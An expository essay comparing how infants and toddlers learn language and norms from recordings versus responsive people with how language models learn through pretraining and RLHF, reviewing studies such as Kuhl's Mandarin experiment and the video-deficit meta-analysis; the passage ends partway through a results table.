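# Passive exposure and contingent social feedback in learning norms: children and language models

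## The question and its terms

Children learn a language, and the rules of the group that speaks it, partly from what they see and hear around them and partly from how people respond to what they do. Developers train language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on two sources that seem similar, first a vast amount of existing text and later judgments of the answers the model produces. Whether the comparison is informative depends on what each source contributes, and psychologists have spent decades separating the effects of the two in children.

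In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) exposed nine-month-old American babies to Mandarin either in person or on television. In person, a speaker about three feet away read aloud from picture books, showed the baby toys, made eye contact and used the baby's name. Other babies watched the same speakers with the same books and toys on a television at the same distance, filmed so that the speakers seemed to look straight at them. Only the babies who had met the speakers in person became better at telling apart two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. Psychologists call the wider pattern, in which young children learn less from video than from the same content shown in person, the video deficit. The sights and sounds were much alike in the two conditions, but the babies watching television could not affect what the speaker did next.

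### Exposure, response and evaluation

Passive exposure means learning from material that does not change in response to the learner, such as a television programme or a book. The word "passive" describes the material, and the learner may still be working hard, guessing what comes next and noticing when the guess is wrong. Exposure to live people can also be passive, as when a child listens to two adults argue and has no effect on the argument.

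Contingent feedback is a response from another party that depends, in timing or content, on what the learner has just done. It need not contain any judgment. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment in which mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with a vowel or a simple word. The answers did not praise the babble, yet the babies picked up their sound patterns when they followed the babies' own babble. They did not when recordings of the mother's replies were played out of step with it. Adults also often imitate the baby's sound, which *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* lists among the ordinary forms of reply.

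Evaluative feedback is contingent feedback that marks the learner's act as better or worse, e.g. approval, correction or a score. It can come from someone the learner never meets, such as an examiner who receives a pupil's essay by post and sends back "4 out of 10". The pupil learns little from that score because, unlike a correction, it doesn't show what a better essay would look like.

To learn whether contingency itself matters, researchers need a yoked control, a learner who receives the same responses as another learner regardless of its own behaviour. Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021), in *Did I just do that?*, gave six-month-olds a tablet on which coloured shapes appeared within 160 milliseconds of the baby's voice and grew as the voice grew louder. Each control baby watched a replay of the shapes another baby had produced. Within one five-minute session, the babies whose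 voices controlled the display began to vocalise more. A response can therefore encourage an act without coming from a social partner and without ranking the act against a better one. The app did distinguish between sounds to some extent, though, because it did not respond to shrieks and shouts, which its designers did not want to encourage.

### Norms, and the gap between knowing and keeping them

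A social norm is a shared standard of what people in a group should or should not do in a given situation. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) range from the ban on theft to how close one may stand to a person while talking. Social norms differ from common habits. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but the encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that this does not depend on whether they expect others to do the same. The entry also describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they prefer to conform, provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed.

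A norm can also exist where hardly anyone visibly acts on it. The same entry recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. Their efforts to avoid sharing are evidence that they had a rule requiring it, although an observer who counted acts of sharing would have concluded that they had none.

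Psychologists draw the same distinction between a "descriptive norm", which is what most people do, and an "injunctive norm", which is what most people approve or disapprove of. Only an injunctive norm is a social norm in the sense of a shared "should". Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed that the two can differ. They left a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car in a hospital parking garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. The general disapproval of littering was the same for everyone, yet 41% of visitors dropped the handbill when the researchers had littered the floor, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. When an accomplice first dropped a handbill in plain view, drawing attention to the state of the floor, the gap widened to 54% against 6%.

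Watching can teach a learner how people judge behaviour as well as what they do, because watchers also hear people complain, apologise and gossip about offenders. When a parent scolds one child in front of another, the scolding is evaluative feedback for the first child and passive exposure for the second. Written text contains many such scenes, so a learner with only text still has a large record of people judging one another.

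Learning a norm does not guarantee acting on it. Norm knowledge is being able to say or predict what others judge appropriate, and norm compliance is acting as the norm requires, including when another course is tempting. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children at a science museum four scented stickers each. Three- and four-year-olds who were asked how many they *should* share with another child said 1.76 on average, but others of that age who were given a real chance to share gave away only 0.50. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, the averages were 2.00 and 1.71. The gap also appeared within individual children. Of the youngest children given the chance to share, 70% gave less than they said another child ought to give. This was not a last-minute failure of good intentions, since a further group of three- and four-year-olds predicted that they would share only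 0.94 stickers on average.

The same distinction applies to language models. A model that correctly predicts that most people would condemn a certain lie has norm knowledge. It shows norm compliance if it doesn't tell that lie when a user would be pleased to hear it.

### How developers train a language model

A language model estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant. Midtraining continues the next-token training on documents that the developers have selected for some purpose. Demonstration fine-tuning, which engineers usually call supervised fine-tuning, trains the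 model to imitate example answers written by people or other models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes after these. People judge answers, a separate reward model learns from their judgments to score answers, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This training is on-policy when it uses answers the language model has just produced. The order of these stages is standard, though developers repeat and mix them in practice.

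By the definition above, every training stage before RLHF is passive. In pretraining, each prediction is corrected immediately, but the correction comes from a token that was already in the text, and the text continues the same way whatever the model predicted. This is less intuitive for demonstration fine-tuning, since somebody may have written the example answer with great care to teach good conduct, but the example is the same whether the model would have answered well or badly. RLHF is the first stage in which the feedback depends on the model's own conduct.

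The analogy to test, then, is that pretraining resembles watching and RLHF resembles being answered. Some of the cases so far compare as follows.

| What the learner gets | Depends on what it has just done? | Marks that act as better or worse? | From a person on the spot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker on a screen | No | No | No |
| A mother's reply to a babble | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tablet shapes driven by the baby's voice | Yes | Hardly | No |
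| A scolding for one's own act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A scolding of another child, overheard | No | No | Yes |
| Pretraining or midtraining text | No | No | No |
| Example answers in fine-tuning | No | No | No |
| A reward model's score in RLHF | Yes | Yes | No |

The first half of the analogy fits well, but the second half fits less closely because no stage of training matches the mother's reply. In RLHF, a program grades the model's output, which is most like an examiner writing "4 out of 10". People who chat with a finished model do reply to what it has just written, but this doesn't change the model's internal numbers unless the developer later trains on those replies.

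### The analogy in AI writing

AI researchers compared machines with babies in this way before chatbots trained by RLHF existed. In *Listen, Interact and Talk*, Zhang, Yu and Xu (2017) objected that an agent trained on a fixed dataset captures only its statistics, whereas a baby speaks and learns from the consequences. Their learner program discussed pictures with a teacher. The teacher might ask what was on the east side, then respond to the learner's answer with a sentence and a positive or negative number that stood in for a nod or a hug.

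The training objective was the sum of two parts, predicting the teacher's next sentence and maximizing reward. Zhang and colleagues argued that neither was enough alone, because a learner that only imitates repeats the teacher's "yes" and "you" from the wrong side of the conversation, and one that has only rewards almost never produces a sensible sentence by chance. Today's training sequence still divides the work between imitation and reward. Unlike a model in pretraining, however, their learner received even the sentences it imitated as replies to its own speech.

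The best-known statement came three years later, in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues write there that nearly every course on language processing at some point repeats the line "You can't learn language from the radio". They treat the internet as the modern radio and extend the line first to television and then to learning "by yourself". Television adds the sights that radio lacks, but it still gives the viewer nothing to do. However much video a system has watched, it has not thrown a ceramic plate and a paper one to find out which makes the better frisbee. Only the last step, learning "by yourself", concerns other people. The remark about television is therefore about action, though it is easy to mistake for the contrast between the two babies.

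Bisk and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Sachs and others to support the claim that children need perception as well as speech, but this evidence arguably belongs under a different step. According to *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*, deaf parents tried and failed to teach their hearing children spoken English through television. Television supplies pictures along with speech, so the failure points to the lack of a social partner at least as much as to a lack of perception.

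Bisk and colleagues also thought that training on text was close to diminishing returns, but models built on text pretraining have improved greatly since 2020. Their social argument does not depend on that forecast. They held that a speaker learns what words do by seeing their effect on other people. They also asked how a dialogue system could learn what hurts a particular person, which is already a question about norms. "Don't be a fool!" is playful to one listener and wounding to another who once struggled at school. By their standard, a score would be a poor substitute for seeing such effects, since it grades an utterance without showing what the utterance did to anyone.

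*A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cites the finding that babies learn from a Chinese tutor in person but not from a recording, and infers that a learner needs some prior skills before video becomes useful. It proposes teaching a machine its first words through a simulated caregiver. In *Learning English with Peppa Pig*, Nikolaus, Alishahi and Chrupała (2022) found more encouraging evidence for passive learning. They trained a model on about ten hours of dialogue from the children's cartoon, and it learned to link common nouns and verbs with what they look like on screen. The best version started from components already trained on other speech and video. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents the older view that spoken conversation between people who share a scene is the basic setting of language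 and the one in which children first learn it.

### Two differences that are plain from the start

A language model gets far more material than any child. Kuhl and colleagues counted an average of 33,120 Mandarin syllables over roughly five hours of live sessions. At that rate, ten hours of speech a day for ten years is about 240 million syllables. Bisk and colleagues mention a 2014 project that computed representations of words from 840 billion tokens, over three thousand times as many, and developers now train language models on even larger collections. A source that teaches a baby nothing in five hours may be enough to teach a model at that scale, so an infant's failure to learn from a recording is weak evidence that a model will fail to learn from text.

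Babies' attention also varies with how speech is presented. Observers in the Mandarin study rated each infant's attention from 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 3.53 with a live speaker, 2.79 with video and 1.48 with sound alone. A live speaker may have taught more partly by holding the baby's attention. A language model does not need a partner for this, because the pretraining algorithm computes a prediction for every token, however dull the passage. But attention probably does not explain all of a live partner's value, since the babies who saw the video attended more than those who only heard the sound, yet learned no more.

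## Infants learning from people and from recordings

Young babies can tell apart speech sounds from languages they have never heard. Between six and twelve months they lose much of this ability, while they get better at the sounds of their own language. Kuhl and colleagues ran their Mandarin study to find out whether a few hours of a foreign language could reverse the loss, and whether babies had to hear it from a live person. The researchers had reason to expect that a live person might matter, because white-crowned sparrows reject the song of another species when they hear it on tape but learn the same song from a live bird.

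### The Mandarin experiments

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes to hear either Mandarin or English. Each baby had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, each with ten minutes of reading and fifteen of play. Four speakers took turns, so the babies heard a range of voices, and all used the high-pitched, exaggerated speech that adults often use with babies. The babies sat on a blanket in groups of one to three, and their mothers stayed in the room without joining in. The English group served as a control, with the same kind of sessions but no Mandarin.

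A second experiment, with another 32 babies, replaced the speakers with recordings and kept the same schedule. Half of the babies saw and heard the recordings, and the other half only heard them.

The researchers then tested all the babies on two computer-generated Mandarin syllables, roughly *qi* and *xi* in the standard Roman spelling. The syllables had the same vowel, pitch and length, and differed only in how quickly the opening hiss grew louder. It reached full loudness after about 30 milliseconds in one and about 100 in the other. Adults who grew up with Mandarin distinguish the two almost perfectly, but American adults do significantly worse.

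Since a nine-month-old can't say whether two sounds differ, the researchers used a head-turn test. A loudspeaker repeats one of two syllables, then on some trials switches to the other for six seconds. If the baby turns its head in that time, a toy bear bangs a drum or a toy monkey plays the cymbals. The baby first learns this rule with the new syllable played slightly louder, then does 30 trials without the volume difference. On about half of these the sound doesn't change, which helps identify babies who turn often whether or not it changes. The score is the average of two percentages: how often the baby turned when the sound changed, and how often it kept still when the sound stayed the same. A baby who always turned or never turned would score 50%, so that is the score expected by chance. The experimenter who judged the turns could not hear the syllables, and the parent wore headphones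 playing music.

The babies who had met Mandarin speakers averaged 65.7%, compared with 56.7% for the English group. The two groups did equally well on an English contrast, "ra" and "la", so the Mandarin group wasn't simply better at the test. Its score did not differ significantly from that of babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. Babies returned for the test 2 to 12 days after their last session, and those who waited longer did no worse. Neither group exposed to recordings did better than the English group, and both did significantly worse than the babies who had met Mandarin speakers.

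| Group | Babies who finished, of 16 | Mandarin syllables heard (average) | Attention, 1 to 5 | Score on the Mandarin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | 33,120 | 3.53 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 | None | 3.59 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin on DVD | 15 | 49,866 | 2.79 | No better than live English |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 | 49,866 | 1.48 | No better than live English |

The recordings failed even though they contained about 50% more speech than the live sessions, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the failure. Natural versions of the two test syllables made up 6.5% of what the live group heard and 7.0% of what the recorded groups heard, or about 2,150 examples from a person and about 3,500 from a recording.

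### What the two experiments leave open

The famous comparison between live and recorded Mandarin has a weaker design than the one between live Mandarin and live English. Kuhl and colleagues randomised babies within each experiment, but they ran the recordings as a separate experiment, so they did not randomly assign babies to a live speaker or a recording. Dropout also differed, with 11 of 32 babies failing to finish the live sessions, compared with four of 32 for the recordings. If the babies who left the live Mandarin sessions were fussier than the ten who stayed, the results would make live teaching look somewhat better than it is. This is less of a worry for the comparison with live English, because the English group lost almost as many babies.

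The groups were also small. If the published standard errors are right, the nine-point advantage of live Mandarin over English could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to about 16 points. The finding that recordings had no effect is similarly uncertain, because with 15 babies in one group and 11 in the other, the study would probably have missed a gain of three or four points from the DVD.

Even if the difference is as large as it looks, the design can't show what caused it. The live speakers were physically present, could react to the babies, and held their attention better, and switching to recordings changed all three at once. The study had no yoked control, such as a live speaker who followed a script regardless of what the baby did.

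### Another baby at the screen

Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Patricia Kuhl later randomly assigned 31 nine-month-olds to watch videos of foreign speech either alone or beside another baby. According to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018), recordings of brain activity suggested that the babies with company processed the sounds more maturely. The amount of exposure, the number of videos and the babies' motor ability did not explain the difference. Babies also did better the more often the researchers paired them with new partners. Kuhl's explanation is that company makes babies more alert.

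The other baby knew no Mandarin, so whatever it contributed was not language instruction. How much a baby learns from a recording can therefore depend on what else is happening in the room. This slightly complicates the earlier study, because some of the babies who learned from live speakers had other babies on the blanket with them.

The videos in this study were only partly passive exposure. They played on a touchscreen, and the babies quickly learned to touch it to start a video. They could therefore control when each video started, but the person in it could not respond to anything they did. Babies in both groups had this control, yet those in pairs still had an advantage, and the number of touches did not account for it.

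The evidence comes from brain responses that the researchers associate with the earliest stages of learning sounds, which falls short of using a language. The study also had no group with a live speaker, so it cannot show how much a companion would reduce the difference between learning from a recording and learning from a person.

### Baby videos and first words

*Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?* (DeLoache, Chiong and colleagues, 2010) tested whether infants learn words from the kind of video that many parents buy in the belief that it will benefit their children. Children aged 12 to 18 months watched a popular DVD at home several times a week for four weeks, and learned no more of its words than a control group did. The children who learned the most watched no video, but their parents had tried to teach them the same words during everyday activities. Parents who liked the DVD tended to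 overestimate how much their child had learned from it.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Robb, Richert and Wartella (2009), in *Just a talking book?*, randomly assigned children aged 12 to 15 months to watch *Baby Wordsworth*, a DVD about words for things around the house. These children watched it over six weeks, with a language assessment after every five viewings, and showed no detectable gain from watching.

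Both studies have a weakness that makes it hard to detect learning from a screen. Dayanim and Namy (2015), in *Infants learn Baby Signs from Video*, pointed out that infants regularly hear the words used in such studies away from the video. Children in every group, including the control groups, learned some of the words, and everything else the children heard that month could mask a modest effect of the DVD. Dayanim and Namy therefore used baby signs, gestures that stand for words, and made sure that infants in the video condition saw them only on video. These infants did learn from the screen.

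Comparing the DVD with parents who taught the words themselves doesn't isolate the effect of the screen. A parent can name the cup while the child is holding it and try again at breakfast, so the two conditions also differ in how the words are taught.

### The average over many studies

Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, pooled 122 comparisons from 59 reports on children up to six years old. The studies covered much more than language, such as copying an adult's actions or finding a hidden toy. The accompanying open dataset, *Video deficit*, includes 3,004 children, only about 25 per comparison.

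Children learned from video, but on average they did about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) worse than with the same kind of lesson in person. Education Week (2020) translated this result into percentiles. If the typical child taught by video scored at the 50th percentile, the typical child taught in person would score at the 69th. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child taught in person would outscore a randomly chosen child taught by video about 65 times in 100.

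The average also conceals large differences by age and task, which Strouse and Samson reported in a supplement.

| Comparisons included | Average deficit, in standard deviations | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.41 to 0.66 |
| Children under 3 | 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.77 |
| Children aged 3 and over | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| Finding a hidden object | 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.40 |
| Imitating actions | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.76 |
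| Learning language | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.41 |

The deficit falls by more than half after the third birthday, and by that age children can clearly learn words from a screen. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a 2024 review of research on children aged 3 to 11, lists many experiments in which children knew more of the target words after watching a video than before. In several, they also outscored children who had seen no video or a version without the words.

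Strouse and Samson found a significantly larger deficit for finding a hidden object than for any other kind of task. In a typical version, a two-year-old watches on a screen as someone hides a toy in another room, then goes in to look for it. The deficit for language is much smaller, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. On the same bell-curve assumption, the child taught in person would do better in about 58 pairs out of 100.

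The deficits in the Mandarin study and the DVD study by DeLoache and colleagues look unusually large. Strouse and Samson calculated them as 1.39 and 1.31, and none of the other 19 language comparisons exceeds 0.67. Small samples may have exaggerated both results. A month of exposure may also bring out a difference that a short word-learning task misses, or some of the small differences may come from tasks on which neither group learned much. The pooled figures cannot show which explanation is right for speech sounds, because the Mandarin study is the only one of the 59 reports that tested whether children could tell such sounds apart.

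Strouse and Samson found no reliable difference between live and pre-recorded video. In ten of the fifteen comparisons with live video, however, the person on the screen could not see the child. The other five used a two-way connection, but all of them concerned language, which children tend to learn only slightly less well from video than in person. The pooled result therefore cannot separate the effect of the connection from that of the task, and it does not settle whether responsiveness matters.

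#### Is the average too large?

Strouse and Samson warned that publication bias and problems with study quality may have inflated their estimate. Publication bias arises when studies with striking results reach journals and studies that find no difference do not. The supplement records which reports had passed peer review, which allows a rough check. The 100 comparisons from peer-reviewed reports have a simple average deficit of 0.68, while the other 22, from theses, conference papers and similar sources, average 0.23.

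Unlike the pooled estimates, these averages give every comparison equal weight, and the second set contains a larger share of language studies. But the gap remains among language studies alone, where the average is 0.49 for the peer-reviewed comparisons and 0.12 for the rest. With only ten comparisons in one group and eleven in the other, these figures can't serve as a corrected estimate, but they suggest that the true average is below half a standard deviation and may be quite small for language.

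Newer work still finds that children learn less from recordings than from live demonstrations, at least when imitating actions. In *2-Year-Olds Learning From 2D Media With and Without Parental Support* (2021), parents helped their two-year-olds learn a set of actions from a tablet. The help was useful, but the children still scored 0.74 standard deviations below a comparison group of 93 who had seen the actions performed live, even though the tablet showed each action three times and the live demonstrator only twice. The study provides little evidence about language learning.

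### Recordings that restored a lost ability

During their first year, babies get worse at telling apart foreign speech sounds. They also get worse at telling apart faces of unfamiliar races, individual monkeys and the rhythms of foreign music. Studies of these other abilities are closer to the Mandarin study than word-learning studies are, because they also test whether exposure can bring back an ability that has faded, and recordings have sometimes done so.

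*Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* (Friendly, Rendall and Trainor, 2013) describes two cases of infants learning from recordings. In one, babies of 8 to 10 months watched daily videos of women of another race who introduced themselves by name. After three weeks, the babies recovered their sensitivity to differences between faces of that race. In the other, 12-month-olds heard foreign rhythms on a CD at home and recovered the ability to process them. The researchers told the parents not to draw attention to the music and to go about their normal routines.

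The second case is close to pure passive exposure, but Friendly and colleagues point out that the CD may have been playing while parents and babies were interacting. In the face study, the women spoke to the camera and gave their names, and the researchers did not test whether silent faces would have worked as well. Another experiment suggests that names can matter a good deal. Six-month-olds looked at pictures of monkeys over several months. Some heard a parent call each monkey by its own name, others heard the parent call them all "monkey", and a third group only looked. At nine months, only the babies who had heard individual names could still tell new monkeys apart. The pictures were equally unresponsive for all three groups, but the individual names directed attention to what made each face different.

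Friendly and colleagues had parents and their babies, aged about eleven and a half months, listen to a story on CD twice a day for two weeks while following it in a picture book. Each of the four monkeys in the story had the recorded calls of one real rhesus monkey. Each session lasted about six and a half minutes, for a total of roughly three hours. On a later head-turn test with the voices of different monkeys, these babies scored more than a standard deviation higher than untrained babies of the same age. They also did slightly better than untrained six-month-olds, who had not yet lost the ability to tell monkeys apart by voice.

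The rhesus monkey sounds came from a CD, so the monkeys could not respond to the babies. However, parents were present in every group and had instructions to keep the babies engaged. The experiment shows that the source of a sound need not be a live partner, but not whether the baby needs one nearby.

Recordings can also teach babies something about speech. Kuhl and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which infants learned a small set of syllables from an artificial language through sound alone. At six to eight months, for instance, infants can find the words in a continuous stream by learning which syllables tend to follow which. Kuhl and colleagues argued that real Mandarin is much harder, with tens of thousands of syllables from several speakers and nothing to single out the sounds that matter. If they are right, a live person helps most when the learner has to find the relevant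 pattern in a large and varied stream. The successful face videos fit this reading, since they showed little besides one woman at a time, but no experiment described here has varied the complexity of the material while holding everything else constant.

### From "less" to "nothing"

Later accounts of the Mandarin study tend to make stronger claims than the original. In a chapter for the OECD, Kuhl and Ferjan Ramírez write that babies learned only from the live sessions, and that those who got recordings performed "at chance, just like the control group". But the control group in the 2003 study scored 56.7%, almost three standard errors above the 50% expected from chance. Those babies had heard no Mandarin but could still hear some of the difference, so the live sessions strengthened a fading ability rather than creating a new one.

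Kuhl and Ferjan Ramírez also argue that social interaction "gates" early language learning, meaning that babies need it to learn at all. The 2003 paper more cautiously described learning as "enhanced by social interaction". The chapter cites further experiments in which babies learned Spanish sounds and words from live tutors. As the chapter describes them, these experiments add to the evidence that live teaching works, but they do not repeat the comparison with recordings.

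The finding that children under three learn less from video than from a person is well supported across many tasks, although the average difference for language is modest and publication bias may have enlarged it. Infants can still learn without a responsive speaker, as they do when they learn signs from a video or the words of an artificial language from a loudspeaker. The claim that they learn nothing from video fits only particular results, such as the finding that five hours of recorded Mandarin produced no measurable gain in nine-month-olds. Even there, the groups were too small to rule out a slight benefit.

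## What a responsive partner adds

A person in the room differs from a recording in at least four ways that could help a young child learn. She is more exciting to watch, her gaze and pointing show what she is talking about, and she responds at the right moment. The objects she handles are also solid, so the child doesn't have to match a flat picture to a real object. Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

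| What a live partner may add | What should happen if this explains the advantage |
|---|---|
| Attention and arousal | A recording that holds children's attention equally well should teach equally well |
| Cues to what a word refers to | A recording should teach well if the speaker's gaze and pointing are easy to follow |
| Well-timed responses | Video chat should work, but a replay of the same chat should fail with a different child |
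| Real objects | Children should struggle to move between a screen and real objects, in either direction, even with a live teacher |

### Kuhl's social gating hypothesis

Infants can learn simple syllable patterns from a loudspeaker, but hours of recorded Mandarin had no measurable effect. To explain this difference, Kuhl (2007) proposed in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* that the parts of the brain that deal with other people control when this pattern learning works on natural speech. Such a gate would keep infants from doing useless calculations on sounds that don't come from people.

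Kuhl offered two versions of the hypothesis. In the motivation version, a live person raises the baby's attention and arousal, so the baby takes in and remembers more of the speech. Babies in the live Mandarin sessions watched the door expectantly and became excited when the tutor arrived, while those who got recordings did not. In the information version, the tutor looks at the toy she is naming and the baby follows her gaze, which helps the baby pick out the word, and the sounds in it, from the stream of speech. Kuhl left open whether one or both were right.

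Kuhl's later chapter, *Social Mechanisms in Early Language Acquisition*, added two more possible gates, a sense that the tutor is "like me" and a set of brain mechanisms that link perceiving an action with performing it. Both raise the question of what counts as a social partner. Young songbirds that press a key to play a song will learn it, so in some birds control over the sound can replace a live tutor.

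### Attention

Attention matters to some degree even for simple material. Kuhl cites a study in which ten-month-olds who attended closely learned a pattern in speech sounds that less attentive babies missed. To test whether more attention would help babies learn from the recorded Mandarin, Kuhl's group put the original videos on a touchscreen and let babies start the clips themselves. In preliminary results, brain responses at one site on the left of the head distinguished the two Mandarin sounds, but the babies' head turns did not. Kuhl attributes this partial learning to greater attention, but the touchscreen also gave the babies control over the video, so attention may not be the only cause.

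Video chat provides a cleaner test. In *Baby FaceTime*, children aged 12 to 25 months either talked with an on-screen partner in real time or watched recordings of one, and the partner taught them words, actions and patterns. Children in both conditions were attentive and responsive, but only those in real conversations timed their responses to fit the partner's. Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley, in *Temporal Contingency Augments Attention to a Referent in a Word Learning Task*, count this among the experiments in which young children learned better from video chat than from a recording. If so, attention alone can't explain the difference in learning, though children who look at a screen for the same length of time may still differ in how excited they are.

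### Cues to what a word refers to

Kuhl's group tested the idea that a live partner helps by giving babies information, filming nine-month-olds with live Spanish tutors. When the tutor brought out a new toy, babies who looked back and forth between her and the toy later showed more learning of Spanish sounds than those who gazed at only one or the other. This is a correlation, and babies who are generally more alert might both shift their gaze more and learn more.

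Experiments on gaze give firmer support. Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021), in *Do the Eyes Have It?*, reviewed 77 papers on children up to two years old and found considerable evidence that a speaker's gaze helps infants connect a word with an object. They were less sure whether infants understand gaze as a sign that someone is telling them something, or whether gaze is just very good at steering their attention. One study in the review supports the second explanation. Moments when parent and infant attended to the same object predicted later vocabulary only if the infant kept looking at the object, and an infant's sustained looking predicted vocabulary even when the parent's attention was elsewhere. Kuhl's two versions are difficult to separate because a cue that carries information also directs attention.

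Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the importance of faces. In *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning*, Birulés, Goupil and colleagues (2023) report that infants watching screens look at faces 30 to 90% of the time, but that faces make up only about 10 to 30% of what infants see when they play freely. By their first birthday, infants often attend to the same toy as a parent with little help from the parent's face, and the parent's hands seem to be a better guide.

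A filmed speaker can look and point too, yet children learn less from recordings. The recording must therefore make these cues harder to see or give children less reason to use them.

### Timing and the yoked control

Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) included a yoked control in *Skype Me!*, their study of verb learning, to test whether a teacher's responses matter. According to the Society for Research in Child Development's press release *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013), they randomly assigned 36 two-year-olds to learn from a person in the room, a person on video chat, or a recording of that person teaching another child.

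In the task described in *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* (Lovato and Waxman, 2016), the experimenter taught four invented verbs. She performed each action and named it in full sentences, such as "I'm meeping this toy" for a way of turning something. In the room and on video chat, she first used the child's name and played with the child. Children in the yoked group saw the same kind of teaching, but she was responding to what someone else had done.

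For the test, the children watched two clips side by side from *Sesame Beginnings*. In one, the characters performed the action the child had been taught, and in the other they did something else. A voice asked, "Where is meeping?" Children taught in person or by video chat looked significantly longer at the correct action, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The yoked group showed no sign of learning. Since the characters in the clips were new, the successful children had applied the word beyond the woman and toy they learned it from.

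This result suggests that screens themselves don't prevent learning. It also counts against an explanation based only on visible cues, because the recorded teacher performed the same actions and used the same verbs. But with about twelve children in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the live teacher.

The yoked control also removes more than timing. A child watching the recording may have heard the teacher use another child's name and react to things that had not happened in the room. Some children may have noticed that the conversation was not meant for them and stopped trying to follow it. The experiment therefore shows the combined value of responsive timing, personal content and the attention that both attract. *Blicking through video chats* (Roseberry, 2011), an earlier dissertation on the same experiment, adds that looking at the teacher's eyes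 during responsive training predicted how well children learned the verbs.

#### Timing without a person

Tsuji and colleagues removed almost every social cue except timing. They showed 40 Japanese toddlers, aged 14 to 17 months, two "teachers" that were faceless abstract shapes. One shape jumped and beeped when the toddler looked at it, and turned when the toddler looked to the side. The other replayed movements that an earlier toddler had triggered. Each shape then turned repeatedly towards one of two objects while a distorted voice named that object.

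The toddlers followed the direction of both shapes equally well but did not learn the words. They looked at the object the shape had named whether they heard the name they had been taught or an unfamiliar one. With the unfamiliar word, this tendency was stronger after the responsive shape, although Tsuji and colleagues found the difference in an unplanned analysis. The responsive shape seems to have made the object more interesting without teaching the toddlers its name.

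In a study that Lovato and Waxman describe, a video that responded to touch helped younger toddlers learn a word only when they had to touch the right place on the screen. Two-year-olds watched an actress on a tablet take objects out of boxes and name one of them a "toma". One version of the video played without waiting for the child, another paused until the child touched anywhere on the screen, and a third required the child to touch the particular box to see what was inside. The researchers then asked the child to pick the toma from four objects. Children aged 30 to 36 months learned the word in every version, but those aged 24 to 30 months learned it only when they had to touch the box. A prompt response was therefore not enough for the younger group, since touching anywhere on the screen also produced one. Touching the correct box probably helped because it drew the child's attention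 to the object just before the actress named it.

Machines can teach better when they respond more richly. Kuhl describes a robot that spent two weeks in a daycare centre with children aged 18 to 24 months. When a child handed it a toy, the robot turned its head to the child, named the toy in a Finnish sentence and took it with its pincer. The children's knowledge of ten Finnish words rose significantly, while their knowledge of ten English comparison words did not change. Some children learned all ten Finnish words and repeated them during the day, and those who had the longest unbroken exchanges with the robot learned the most. The partner evidently does not have to be human. But the study had no second robot that named toys regardless of what the children did, so it can't show that the robot's responses caused the learning.

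### When responsiveness on a screen was not enough

Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, ran a larger test with a different result. They taught a new word to 176 toddlers, half aged about 24 months and half about 30 months. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responsive or unresponsive, which gave four conditions, each with 22 children from each age group. When responsive, she used the child's name, made eye contact and waited if the child became distracted. When unresponsive, she smiled and looked up at scripted moments and kept talking whatever the child did. The important addition is the group with an unresponsive speaker in the room, which *Skype Me!* lacked.

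The task was deliberately difficult. The speaker put one unfamiliar object into an opaque bucket and another into a transparent bin. She looked into the bucket and said, "Here's a modi!" and three more sentences containing the word. At that moment the child could see only the other object, and could learn the word only by working out from the speaker's gaze that she meant the hidden one. Another researcher, who did not know which object was the modi, then asked the child to choose it from real objects. Each child had four tries, two with the original objects and two with copies in a different colour, so guessing would give two correct answers on average.

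| Speaker | 24 months: correct out of 4 | 30 months: correct out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 (above chance) | 3.09 (above chance) |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 (above chance) |
| On screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

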